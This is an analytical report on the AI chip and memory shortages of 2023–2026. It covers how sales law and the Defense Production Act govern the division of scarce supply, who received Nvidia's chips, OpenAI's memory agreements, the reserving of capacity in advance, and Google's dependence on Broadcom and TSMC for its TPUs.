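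A non-cancellable order mainly binds the buyer, who must pay even if it no longer wants the chips. If carmakers had placed such orders before the pandemic, they would have paid for unwanted chips during the slump, but they would probably have kept their place in the queue. Non-cancellable orders also make double ordering expensive, but they don't secure chips from a factory that has stopped production.

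If a contract doesn't specify how a seller should divide limited supply, US sales law may apply. Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. Section 2-615 excuses a seller if delivery becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides assumed would not happen. If the seller can still deliver part of what it owes, it must divide what it can deliver among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way and notify them. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the seller may also set some aside for regular customers without a current contract and for its own further manufacturing.

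Suppose an earthquake halves the output of a supplier that owes 90 units to lab A and 110 to lab B. If the supplier divided the remaining 100 in proportion, A would get 45 and B 55. If it first set aside 20 for a regular customer without a contract, A would get 36 and B 44. The supplier would find it much harder to defend giving A its full 90 and B only 10, the split that created the 3-to-1 lead in the worked example.

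But section 2-615 does not excuse a seller merely because demand or prices have risen. A war or the unexpected closure of a major plant could excuse a seller, though the AI boom of 2023 would not have. Suppliers still had to deliver what they had promised, and the rule did not help companies that had no such promise.

The rule may not apply to some of the contracts that matter most to AI labs. It covers sales of goods, and a lab that rents computing power is usually buying a service. A court might apply it by analogy, but the lab would be safer with an explicit allocation clause in its cloud contract. Foundries and their customers can also choose to have the law of Taiwan or another country govern their contracts. The United Nations convention on international sales, which covers many cross-border contracts, excuses a seller for obstacles beyond its control but has no specific rule for dividing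 the remaining supply among buyers.

Some of the most important relationships depend on trust more than on law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract after nearly 30 years of business. Individual purchase orders presumably still bind them. According to CNAS, TSMC also reserves capacity for customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more, because they have a long record of reliable demand, which a new chip designer lacks.

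### Government orders that override the queue

The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the government attach a priority rating to a contract it considers necessary for national defense. The law defines national defense broadly enough to include emergencies such as pandemics. A company must generally accept a rated order and fill it before its ordinary ones, and the rating passes down to its suppliers. The act protects the company from damages claims by customers it delays as a result. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code also excuses a seller who fails to deliver because of a government order.

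The government used this power for COVID-19 vaccines by rating its contracts with vaccine makers, so American suppliers of materials such as filters and bioreactor bags had to serve those manufacturers first. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to allow more exports of raw materials. That June, the government removed the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines it had not authorized for domestic use. Suppliers to those three companies could then decide which orders to fill first.

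The government made no comparable effort to move carmakers up the queue for chips. The Commerce Department thought companies were best placed to handle the immediate shortage, and concentrated on gathering data, bringing buyers and producers together and watching for factory closures. The government might intervene more in a war over Taiwan. A rated order could then put an AI lab with defense contracts ahead of a rival that had ordered earlier. The order could bind Nvidia or an American cloud company, but it would not give the government the same power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

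### Packaging and the H100 shortage

Limited packaging capacity caused the H100 shortage. Nvidia vice president Charlie Boyle said that neither wafer production nor a misjudgment of demand was responsible (TrendForce, *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained*, 2023). In September 2023, TSMC chairman Mark Liu said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected to catch up in a year and a half (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023).

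Other companies offered similar packaging but were slow to expand. According to Shilov, one reason was that a failure in advanced packaging can ruin several processors and up to eight stacks of memory, compared with one chip in ordinary packaging.

Even a 20% shortfall gives a supplier a lot of influence. If 160 of the 200 units arrived in the two-lab example, the lab that suppliers served first would finish the year with 150 units and the other with 110. In practice, buyers waited up to 52 weeks for servers with Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*.

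### Whom Nvidia supplied

Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and doesn't raise a price it has quoted, even if demand soars. It serves customers in the order they place purchase orders, but may skip one whose data center isn't ready. Under this system, a rich lab can't overtake a poorer one that ordered earlier just by offering more money.

Cloud companies, which made up about 40% of Nvidia's data-center business, were better placed to order early. Huang said in February 2024 that they knew about coming products, delivery dates and their own allocations. He also said that Nvidia tried to "allocate fairly". Robison noted in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* (2024) that Nvidia had its own reasons to reassure buyers, who might otherwise order more than they needed, as the carmakers had, or turn to its competitor AMD.

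The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips most large buyers received. The 2024 figures cover all of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's figures from the company's disclosures.

| Buyer | H100s, 2023 | Hopper chips, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | about 230,000 |
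| ByteDance | no figure | about 230,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| CoreWeave | about 44,000 | about 197,000 |
| xAI | no figure | 150,000–200,000 |

Tom's Hardware attributes the 2023 purchases to a single quarter, but they probably cover the whole year. Most of the 2024 figures come from Confino's *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (2024), and the range for xAI comes from heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*. The Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance bought weaker chips that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, so their totals overstate the compute they gained.

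Microsoft and Meta at first bought about the same number of Nvidia chips, but a year later Microsoft was buying more than twice as many. Meta had announced in January 2024 that it would buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. Either Omdia's figure for Meta's purchases is too low or Meta received only two-thirds of what it planned. Meta also bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips, more than any other company. Google and Amazon depended less on getting chips from Nvidia because they had designed their own.

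Labs that rented compute depended on its owner's place in the queue for chips. Microsoft's large chip purchases therefore helped OpenAI, in which it was the largest investor. Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic, which used their compute in return. Huang told Patel that Nvidia couldn't make such investments at the time, and that he had failed to see that labs like Anthropic couldn't raise enough money from venture capitalists.

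### How CoreWeave gained

CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. Nvidia also supplied other young cloud companies, including Lambda and Crusoe, according to Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023).

People disagree about whether Nvidia favored these companies. In an interview, Huang rejected the suggestion that Nvidia deliberately spread its scarce chips among them, saying that it doesn't pick winners. But he also said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that Nvidia finances new cloud companies to create a "multipolar world". Nvidia would have good reason to want one, since several of its biggest customers design competing chips.

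The dates partly support Huang's account. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave ordered $100 million of H100s in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out and the rush for chips began. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave later, in a $221 million funding round in April 2023, according to VentureBeat. The early order is enough to explain why CoreWeave had H100s to rent out in early 2023, but not how it got the 197,000 chips it added in 2024.

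Outsiders would also find it hard to tell favoritism from an honest queue. A supplier's investment helps a young company place orders sooner and finish its data centers on time, and both would move it forward under the rules Huang describes. Nvidia could therefore decide who received chips by choosing where to invest, while still following the order of the queue.

CoreWeave's growth did not necessarily take compute away from the leading labs. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to spend potentially billions of dollars renting computing capacity from CoreWeave, so a shortage can change who owns the chips much more than who uses them.

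### How xAI built Colossus

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, when the shortage was already severe. The lab first rented chips from Oracle, using about 15,000 H100s to train Grok-2. Over the first weekend of September 2024, it switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (2024), and no other single AI cluster had as many.

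xAI and Nvidia built the facility and the cluster in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024). By October xAI was already doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips. This speed mattered for more than prestige, because Nvidia could pass over customers whose buildings weren't ready.

xAI also had a great deal of money. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, and an analyst thought the order for its servers, which it split between Dell and Super Micro, might be worth $3 billion or more (Fortune (2024)).

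Musk also diverted Nvidia chips from Tesla to xAI and his social network X. He confirmed this in June 2024 and said that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on (Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024)). One such shipment, to X, contained 12,000 H100s, according to an internal Nvidia memo. Even if all of them had ended up in Colossus, they would have made up only an eighth of it. The diversion may have shortened xAI's wait, but the cluster depended mainly on new deliveries.

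Colossus needed a small part of the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024, so Colossus's first 100,000 were less than 4% of that year's sales. If Nvidia had sold half as many, xAI would still have needed only 7 or 8%. A rich newcomer can therefore catch up in a fairly deep shortage if the supplier is willing to serve it, but not if deliveries stop altogether. If they had stopped at the end of 2023, xAI would have had to keep renting.

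A lab can have the largest cluster without having the most compute. Memphis officials expected xAI's Colossus to draw up to 150 megawatts, a quarter of the 600 megawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

xAI came closer in model quality. Grok 3, which it trained on Colossus, came out in February 2025 and ranked first on Arena for a time. xAI later rented Colossus to Anthropic.

### Whether the order of AI companies changed

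Microsoft remained the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips, while CoreWeave and xAI went from buying almost none to buying about as many as Amazon or Google. The five hyperscalers, the largest owners of AI compute, still kept increasing their combined share of the world's total. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a December 2024 interview that the company was no longer short of chips and was now limited by electricity.

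The order of the labs changed somewhat during the shortage. xAI joined the leading group but did not overtake OpenAI in compute. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the shortage, because the amount of money each lab could raise was also changing.

The AI companies' shortage was also milder than the carmakers'. Carmakers built millions fewer cars, so Toyota overtook GM partly because GM was selling less. Nvidia's sales rose from just over 1 million AI chips in 2023 to more than 2.7 million in 2024. Every buyer with figures for both years received more in 2024, so newcomers could grow without established companies shrinking.

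## OpenAI's memory agreements and buying capacity in advance

In the H100 shortage, buyers' access to chips depended largely on how early they had ordered. In October 2025 OpenAI tried to secure the memory that goes into the chips. It announced agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three main memory makers, for up to 900,000 wafers a month, or about 40% of world output. If OpenAI had bought that much, its rivals would have struggled to find memory for their own chips. A year later, OpenAI had no binding order for that amount.

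The wafers would hold DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, so phone makers and AI companies compete for the same factories.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI (2025) announced on October 1 that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", for Stargate, its data-center project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI gave no price, delivery schedule or minimum purchase, and said details would follow. Samsung (2025) described its own agreement as a letter of intent and promised only to "contribute" to meeting OpenAI's demand. According to the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, the plan covered both ordinary DRAM and HBM.

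A letter of intent usually records what two companies hope to agree on later. It doesn't normally oblige the buyer to buy or the seller to reserve anything.

OpenAI also didn't need the full amount at once. Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, said that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI's Stargate project* (2025). Kim probably meant the monthly rate that OpenAI hoped to reach by then. Taken literally, his figure is a total for the year, which would be only a twelfth of the announced rate.

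Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met about 50 Samsung executives and the chairman of SK Group. Samsung presented the visit as a seminar on AI, and neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the 900,000 wafers as a production target.

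By then the memory makers were in a much stronger position. Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027. SK Hynix said firm contracts and ongoing negotiations covered effectively all its production through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. OpenAI will probably get some of this memory anyway, inside chips from Nvidia and AMD. But it is also developing its own chip with Broadcom, which gives it more reason to secure memory directly.

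### How much memory 900,000 wafers would be

Tom's Hardware estimated that OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month was 40% of world DRAM output, which implies a total of about 2.25 million. The target was also more than double the world's HBM capacity, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025). SK Hynix could make about 160,000 wafers of HBM a month, less than a fifth of the target. To meet it, Samsung and SK Hynix would have had to build factories or divert a lot of capacity from other customers.

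The 40% figure compares a future target with 2025 output. If world output grew by a third before OpenAI reached its target, the share would be 30%. The share measured in gigabytes could be smaller still, because HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If all 900,000 wafers went into HBM, they would yield as many gigabytes as ordinary DRAM made from 10–13% of the world's 2025 wafers.

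OpenAI would also need someone to turn the wafers into usable memory. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix would deliver the wafers uncut, and that it wasn't clear who would cut them and build the HBM stacks. OpenAI would then still need processors, and someone to package them with the memory, to make AI chips.

### Why memory ran short

CNAS attributes the shortage to several causes besides the growth of AI. One is the number of wafers needed to make HBM, which keeps growing because each new generation of AI chips contains more HBM than the last.

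Another factor is that memory makers invested little in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory. In earlier decades they could increase output with fewer new factories by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but that progress has stalled over the past ten years.

Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Prices of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, rose more than 300%. Analysts expected the shortage and higher prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Meta said it would keep some older data centers running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

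TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will also rise, by 121% in 2027, according to Jie. Part of the increase reflects a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive type.

### How far OpenAI caused the price rises

Memory prices were already rising when OpenAI signed its agreements, so the agreements can't have started the rise. At the time, industry sources quoted in the South Korean press warned that demand on this scale could prolong it. The 600% figure covers all of 2025, so it doesn't separate the months before October from those after.

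The agreements could still have raised prices even if OpenAI took no wafers. Phone makers who heard that 40% of world output might go to one customer had good reason to order early and order more than they needed, as carmakers had done in 2021. Memory makers had good reason to wait for better offers. This may have added to the price increase in late 2025, but other AI companies were also buying more memory at the time.

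OpenAI uses much less memory than the target. At the end of 2025 it used about 11–15% of the world's working AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. AI accounts for more than half of DRAM demand, according to CNAS. If AI's share is 55%, and OpenAI needs memory in proportion to its compute, OpenAI accounts for about 6–8% of DRAM demand. Its share of new memory is probably somewhat higher, because its compute has been growing faster than the world's.

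General demand for AI and the earlier cuts in investment are therefore the better explanation for the shortage. Later events support this, since memory was still scarce a year after the agreements even though OpenAI hadn't turned the target into an order.

### How buyers reserve capacity

Buyers can reserve future production in several ways. In a long-term agreement, the buyer and supplier fix quantities for several years, along with either prices or a formula for setting them. A take-or-pay clause makes the buyer pay for the reserved quantity even if it takes less. A lab that reserves 100 units at $1 million each and then needs only 60 still pays $100 million, or about $1.7 million for each unit it uses.

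With a prepayment, the buyer pays part of the price before delivery and the supplier deducts it from later bills. In 2005, for example, Apple agreed to prepay $1.25 billion to five makers of flash memory to secure supplies for its music players through 2010. A buyer can go further and finance the supplier's factory or machines, usually in return for a claim on what they produce.

Suppliers want such commitments because building a factory for demand that then disappears can ruin them. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. A prepayment moves some of that risk to the buyer. It also gives the supplier cash to expand, so prepayments can increase total supply as well as determine who gets it.

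The figures below show how far ahead buyers had reserved production in 2026. The sources are CNAS for TSMC, Jie for the two Korean companies, and *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) for the rest.

| Supplier | Product | Reserved or committed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | HBM | All 2027 supply |
| SK Hynix | Memory | Effectively all production through 2029, including volumes under negotiation |
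| Micron | Memory | More than 75% of shipments for fiscal 2027 |
| TSMC | Most advanced processors | 2-nanometer production through 2028, and a planned Arizona factory before construction began |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centers | Nearly all of 2027, plus one agreement worth about $20 billion |
| Nvidia | AI systems | About 12 gigawatts for OpenAI through 2030 |

### Who can afford to reserve capacity

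Coherent's $20 billion agreement is with a single, unnamed AI company. OpenAI expected to raise about the same amount in its entire November 2026 funding round, according to seldon.report's news digest *7 November 2026* (2026). OpenAI had hoped for more than $30 billion but lowered its target after AI stocks fell. If even OpenAI has to adjust its plans to the stock market, a lab a tenth of its size could hardly make a $20 billion commitment on its own.

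A supplier can help a lab that lacks the money to buy capacity in advance. Nvidia has guaranteed roughly $105 billion for OpenAI's data center in Ohio, a figure that an interviewer put to Altman at an event in November (Constantin (2026), in *'Heroes have flaws'*). Nvidia expects labs that it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year. This support could widen the gap between labs, because it lets a lab reserve more compute than its own finances would allow, while an equally good lab without a backer cannot.

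TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity in 2026, so money alone wasn't enough to secure it. A small company with a new chip design would have even less chance. *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* (Liu, 2026) reports that customers now choose chip designers partly by whether the designers have secured enough production. A lab that wants its own chip therefore needs a partner with reserved capacity, however good the design is.

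Smaller labs that rent their compute have mostly paid more rather than been shut out. They don't usually buy memory or wafers, so the shortage affects them through rental prices. CNAS reports that an hour on an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although the chip dated from 2023 and older hardware normally gets cheaper. When prices rise, a lab with a fixed budget can run fewer experiments, and a university may have to give up some kinds of research. Congress approved $30 million for a national program that gives researchers compute through fiscal 2026, while the hyperscalers planned to invest about $690 billion that year.

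Reserved capacity puts small labs at a disadvantage when they try to grow. A lab can bid for a few thousand chips on the rental market, but catching up with OpenAI takes hundreds of thousands, and other companies may already have reserved the production capacity.

### Altman's warning about double counting

Altman has warned suppliers that some of this reserved demand may not be real. On November 11, the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) published an account of the October 31 meeting at Samsung, based on a record it had obtained of the questions and answers. Asked whether demand for AI, memory and data centers could slow over the next five to ten years, Altman said there would be ups and downs in the short term. He said supply shocks and an anxious period were possible because some demand had been counted twice and only OpenAI and Anthropic were really driving large increases.

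Altman repeated the point publicly at an event held by the news site Semafor on November 16. He said the many companies now making AI chips were all talking to their suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". Duprey notes that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in a month.

Suppose OpenAI needs 100 units of compute, and three chip designers each expect to sell it 60. Together they reserve memory and wafers for 180 units, 80 more than OpenAI will buy. Unlike in the car industry's shortage, this false demand reaches the factories without any buyer ordering the same thing twice.

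SK Hynix reports that customers want more than twice what it can supply, but some of that demand could also be double counted. If rival chip designers are asking for memory to serve the same lab, some of those requests will disappear once the lab chooses between the designers.

But Altman's claim that only two labs drive large increases looks exaggerated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18–24% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If both grew fourfold in 2026 while the world's total grew 3.3-fold, they would account for a quarter to a third of the growth. The true share depends on how much of the remaining compute belongs to cloud companies that hope to rent it to these two labs.

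Altman also had an interest in telling Samsung that other customers' demand is doubtful, because it makes OpenAI's demand look more valuable and could help OpenAI get better terms. But a buyer that wants suppliers to expand would normally avoid raising doubts about demand, and Altman urged more investment in the supply chain at the same meeting. Altman thought that the chip supply chain and data centers would be the main limits on AI for the next few years, and that long-term demand would be enormous. As evidence, Altman said that the heaviest user of AI had gone from about 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a month in early 2020 to 100 billion in early 2026.

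A temporary glut can occur during a long-term shortage. Parekh reports that by the end of November 2026 SpaceX was cutting the rents it charged for AI chips. Memory makers still had little left to sell for 2027 at that point. The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* describes investors' fear of a chip glut. Rents can fall while memory is nearly sold out because rents reflect the chips available today, while buyers sign memory contracts for what they expect to need in a year or more.

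### When a reservation becomes a burden

A long-term contract is partly a bet on future prices. Suppose lab A has promised to pay $10 billion a year for 100 units of compute, and lab B has the same budget but no contract. If the market price rises 40% above the contract price, B can afford only 71 units and A leads by 1.4 to 1. If it falls 40% below, B can rent 167 units, and A is behind because it committed early to the higher price.

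This happened to solar panel makers, who signed long take-or-pay contracts for polysilicon, their main raw material, when it was scarce in the years before 2009. Polysilicon prices collapsed when new factories opened. The German manufacturer SolarWorld stopped buying under its contracts, and in 2016 an American court ordered one of its subsidiaries to pay the supplier Hemlock almost $800 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

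An AI lab could end up in a similar position even if demand for AI kept growing, because its customers might move to a rival. It could try to rent out its spare compute, but it would get a poor price in a glut. The lab's suppliers would share the risk. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centers for its tenants, lost $709 million in one quarter of 2026, according to Duprey.

Reserving one input also helps little if another is missing. A lab with plenty of memory but no packaging can't make more chips, and it may have to keep paying for the memory while it waits. A rival that reserved less, but in the right proportions, could have more working compute.

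A buyer that finances a factory also takes the risk that the factory never works. In 2013 Apple agreed to advance GT Advanced Technologies about $578 million for an Arizona plant that would make sapphire for Apple's devices. The plant couldn't produce enough sapphire of the required quality, and GT filed for bankruptcy within a year.

A supply halt would temporarily leave a lab that had prepaid for chips worse off than if it had not. If lab A in the worked example had prepaid for its 90 units and none arrived, it would still have only its original 60. Its contract might let it recover the money eventually, but it would need cash immediately to outbid other users for existing chips. A rival that had kept its cash could rent those chips first.

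## Google, which designs its chips but does not make them

OpenAI rents almost all its compute from other companies, whereas Google owns its data centers and its lab, Google DeepMind. Most of Google's compute comes from Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that it has designed for its own use since the mid-2010s, so a shortage of Nvidia's chips should hurt Google less than it would hurt any rival. But Google has no chip factories, and in 2026 it couldn't get as many TPUs as it wanted.

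### What Google gains from its own chips

According to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips but have far fewer made.

A company that buys from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit margin on top of the cost of making the chip. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, puts the total cost of Google's seventh-generation TPU server 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia server, so Google could run almost 1.8 times as many servers on the same budget. Google still pays a margin to Broadcom, the American company that helps design most TPUs and arranges their production. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) puts Broadcom's markup at 15–20%.

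Google also gets its TPUs without waiting for Nvidia to fill an order, and it can choose which of its businesses gets each one. It owned 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 4 million of them were probably running, and DeepMind used roughly 40% of those.

The rest serves cloud customers and Google's other products, including ad recommendations and the AI answers in Google Search. The cloud business uses half of the total, but Epoch AI counts the part that serves Gemini models to companies as DeepMind's. DeepMind's share would therefore be above half only if Gemini's business customers used more compute than ads, Search and the other internal products combined, and Epoch guesses that they used less.

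Cloud customers are also becoming more important to Google. Its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned more than a quarter of its operating income from the cloud business. Google could move chips from these customers to DeepMind, but it would lose a lot of money and might break some contracts.

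### How TSMC's capacity limited TPU production

Forecasts of 2026 TPU production first rose from about 2 million to about 4 million. One cause was Google's decision to sell TPU systems to outside customers such as Anthropic, as SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reported. Analysts then cut the forecast to 3 million, reportedly because TSMC couldn't package enough chips. According to CNAS, Google had not secured enough manufacturing capacity to meet its targets for the year.

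The lower forecast was still 50% above the original one, so production was growing, but more slowly than Google wanted. If the million lost TPUs had all been TPUv7s, they would have supplied 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Extra packaging might not have been enough to recover them all, because memory also limited production, as Liu and Chen reported in December 2025 in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*.

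Google relies on Broadcom, and TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from both Broadcom and Nvidia. Both companies need TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which makes the processors for Google's TPUv7 and TPUv8, Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The process had spare capacity in early 2025 but was full by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimated that AI would take just under 60% of its output in 2026, and that smartphones and ordinary computer processors would take most of the rest. Even if AI companies had taken all of the output, they would have had only about two-thirds more than that estimated share.

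TSMC wouldn't have let AI chip customers take all its capacity, because it reserves some for long-standing customers such as Apple, whose business it would still have if AI demand collapsed. Google started using TPUs long ago but has only recently needed millions a year. The investment research firm Fubon, cited in Wccftech's *Google TPU may deliver impressive performance*, considers Google a relative newcomer to high-volume manufacturing and says products from Apple and Nvidia had already filled TSMC's existing lines.

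A long relationship with TSMC apparently does more to protect a customer's existing capacity than to help it get more. Apple also said that a lack of TSMC chips was constraining it, and TSMC turned Nvidia down despite decades of business together. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce.

Google was also willing to commit money. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. But making more TPUs in 2026 would have required factories that TSMC chose not to build in 2023 and 2024.

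### Supply at the end of 2026

TPU production grew quickly during 2026. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined compute grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

These figures suggest that the lower forecast for 2026 was about right. Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter if its third-quarter shipments were 65% higher. If it shipped no more than that in the first quarter, it would have to ship more than 1.2 million in the fourth to reach 3 million for the year. TPUs that Google designed with another partner, MediaTek, would add to the total.

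Forecasts for later years differ much more. Peddie forecasts 5 million TPUs for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports a much higher forecast for 2027. Fubon expects Google to want 12 to 15 million in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Fubon doubts that TSMC could make that many by itself.

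Broadcom says it has secured enough supply to double its AI revenue in fiscal 2027, to about $115 billion, and to double it again in 2028. Customers want even more than that in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. But Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September, "We can ship significantly more" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He was unsure whether customers would have data centers ready for the chips. Growth may therefore be limited by chips for some customers and by data centers for others.

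Manufacturing capacity was still short in December. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that wafers and packaging would probably remain in short supply through 2027 and 2028, and that optical components and circuit boards were also short.

Google has to share Broadcom's supply with its rivals. In April 2026 Broadcom agreed to develop and supply several more generations of TPUs for Google. According to MarketBeat, Broadcom has also agreed to supply more than a gigawatt of TPU-based compute for Anthropic in 2026 and another five gigawatts beginning in 2027. It also makes custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Google has some say over who can buy TPUs because it owns the design, but it can't claim the capacity that Broadcom uses for other companies' chips.

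### Why Google changed its order for 2027

In November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 order for the TPU 8i by about a million chips, or 20%. Broadcom helps design the 8i, which is mainly for running trained models. Kuo expects Google to order more of the TPU 8t, a training chip that the Taiwanese company MediaTek helps design, but the quantity has not been settled (东方财富网, *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*, 2026). Broadcom's shares fell 11% after the news (Seyfferth, *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen*, 2026).

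One explanation is that Google is favoring its lab over its customers. Google has said repeatedly in recent months that research on its most advanced models gets compute first. CFi.CN's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026) attributes the change to limited supplies of chips and data-center power, which led Google to concentrate on those models. OpenAI would find such a switch harder because it would have to renegotiate with the cloud companies that own its chips.

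Investors worried instead that spending on AI was weakening. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, so weak demand seems unlikely. But whether DeepMind gains depends on how many 8t chips Google adds. If Google adds far fewer than a million, it will have less new compute in 2027 than it planned.

The change could also help Google's competitors. Broadcom has more demand for 2027 than it can meet, so it could use the freed capacity for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

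### A second designer but the same factory

Google began using MediaTek partly to save money. Dividing the work among more companies, instead of buying a complete service from Broadcom, lets Google avoid Broadcom's markup. Tan admitted that Broadcom was losing some of the TPU work, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). For the 8t, MediaTek reportedly handles the circuits that move data on and off the chip, as well as the final layout for the factory. TrendForce reports that MediaTek will probably do the same for the next training chip, due in late 2027.

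Using two designers protects Google if one runs late. Tan said in September that the 8i was already shipping ahead of the 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. Tan has an interest in making MediaTek look slow, but if that is true, Google would have waited longer for new chips without Broadcom.

But both designers rely on TSMC. As of late 2025, TSMC planned to increase packaging capacity for MediaTek's Google projects more than sevenfold by 2027, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders* (2025). MediaTek may therefore get Google more of TSMC's capacity, but it can't replace TSMC if production there stops.

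### How exposed other companies' chips are

The table compares the main custom chips at American AI companies. Chip designers rarely name their memory suppliers, so the supplier information comes mostly from press reports.

| Chip | Designers | Processor made by | Memory supplier | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8i and 8t | Google, with Broadcom (8i) or MediaTek (8t) | TSMC | Samsung and SK Hynix | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
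| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon, with outside design firms | TSMC | Not confirmed | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Microsoft | TSMC | SK Hynix | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
| Meta MTIA | Meta and Broadcom | TSMC | Not confirmed | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | OpenAI and Broadcom | TSMC | Not confirmed | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |

If Broadcom failed to deliver, Google would still have the 8t, while Meta and OpenAI would have to find a new partner for their chips. Amazon and Microsoft would lose nothing directly. If SK Hynix stopped production, Google could keep making TPUs with Samsung's memory, but fewer of them, because Samsung has already sold its HBM for 2027. Microsoft would first have to test another company's memory with its chip. None of the five companies could keep up production without TSMC, and losing TSMC's Taiwanese factories alone would stop nearly all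 of it.

Anthropic has considered designing a chip but has none in production. It uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's chips, which protects it against a fault in one design or a cloud company failing to deliver, but not against a failure at TSMC, which makes all three.

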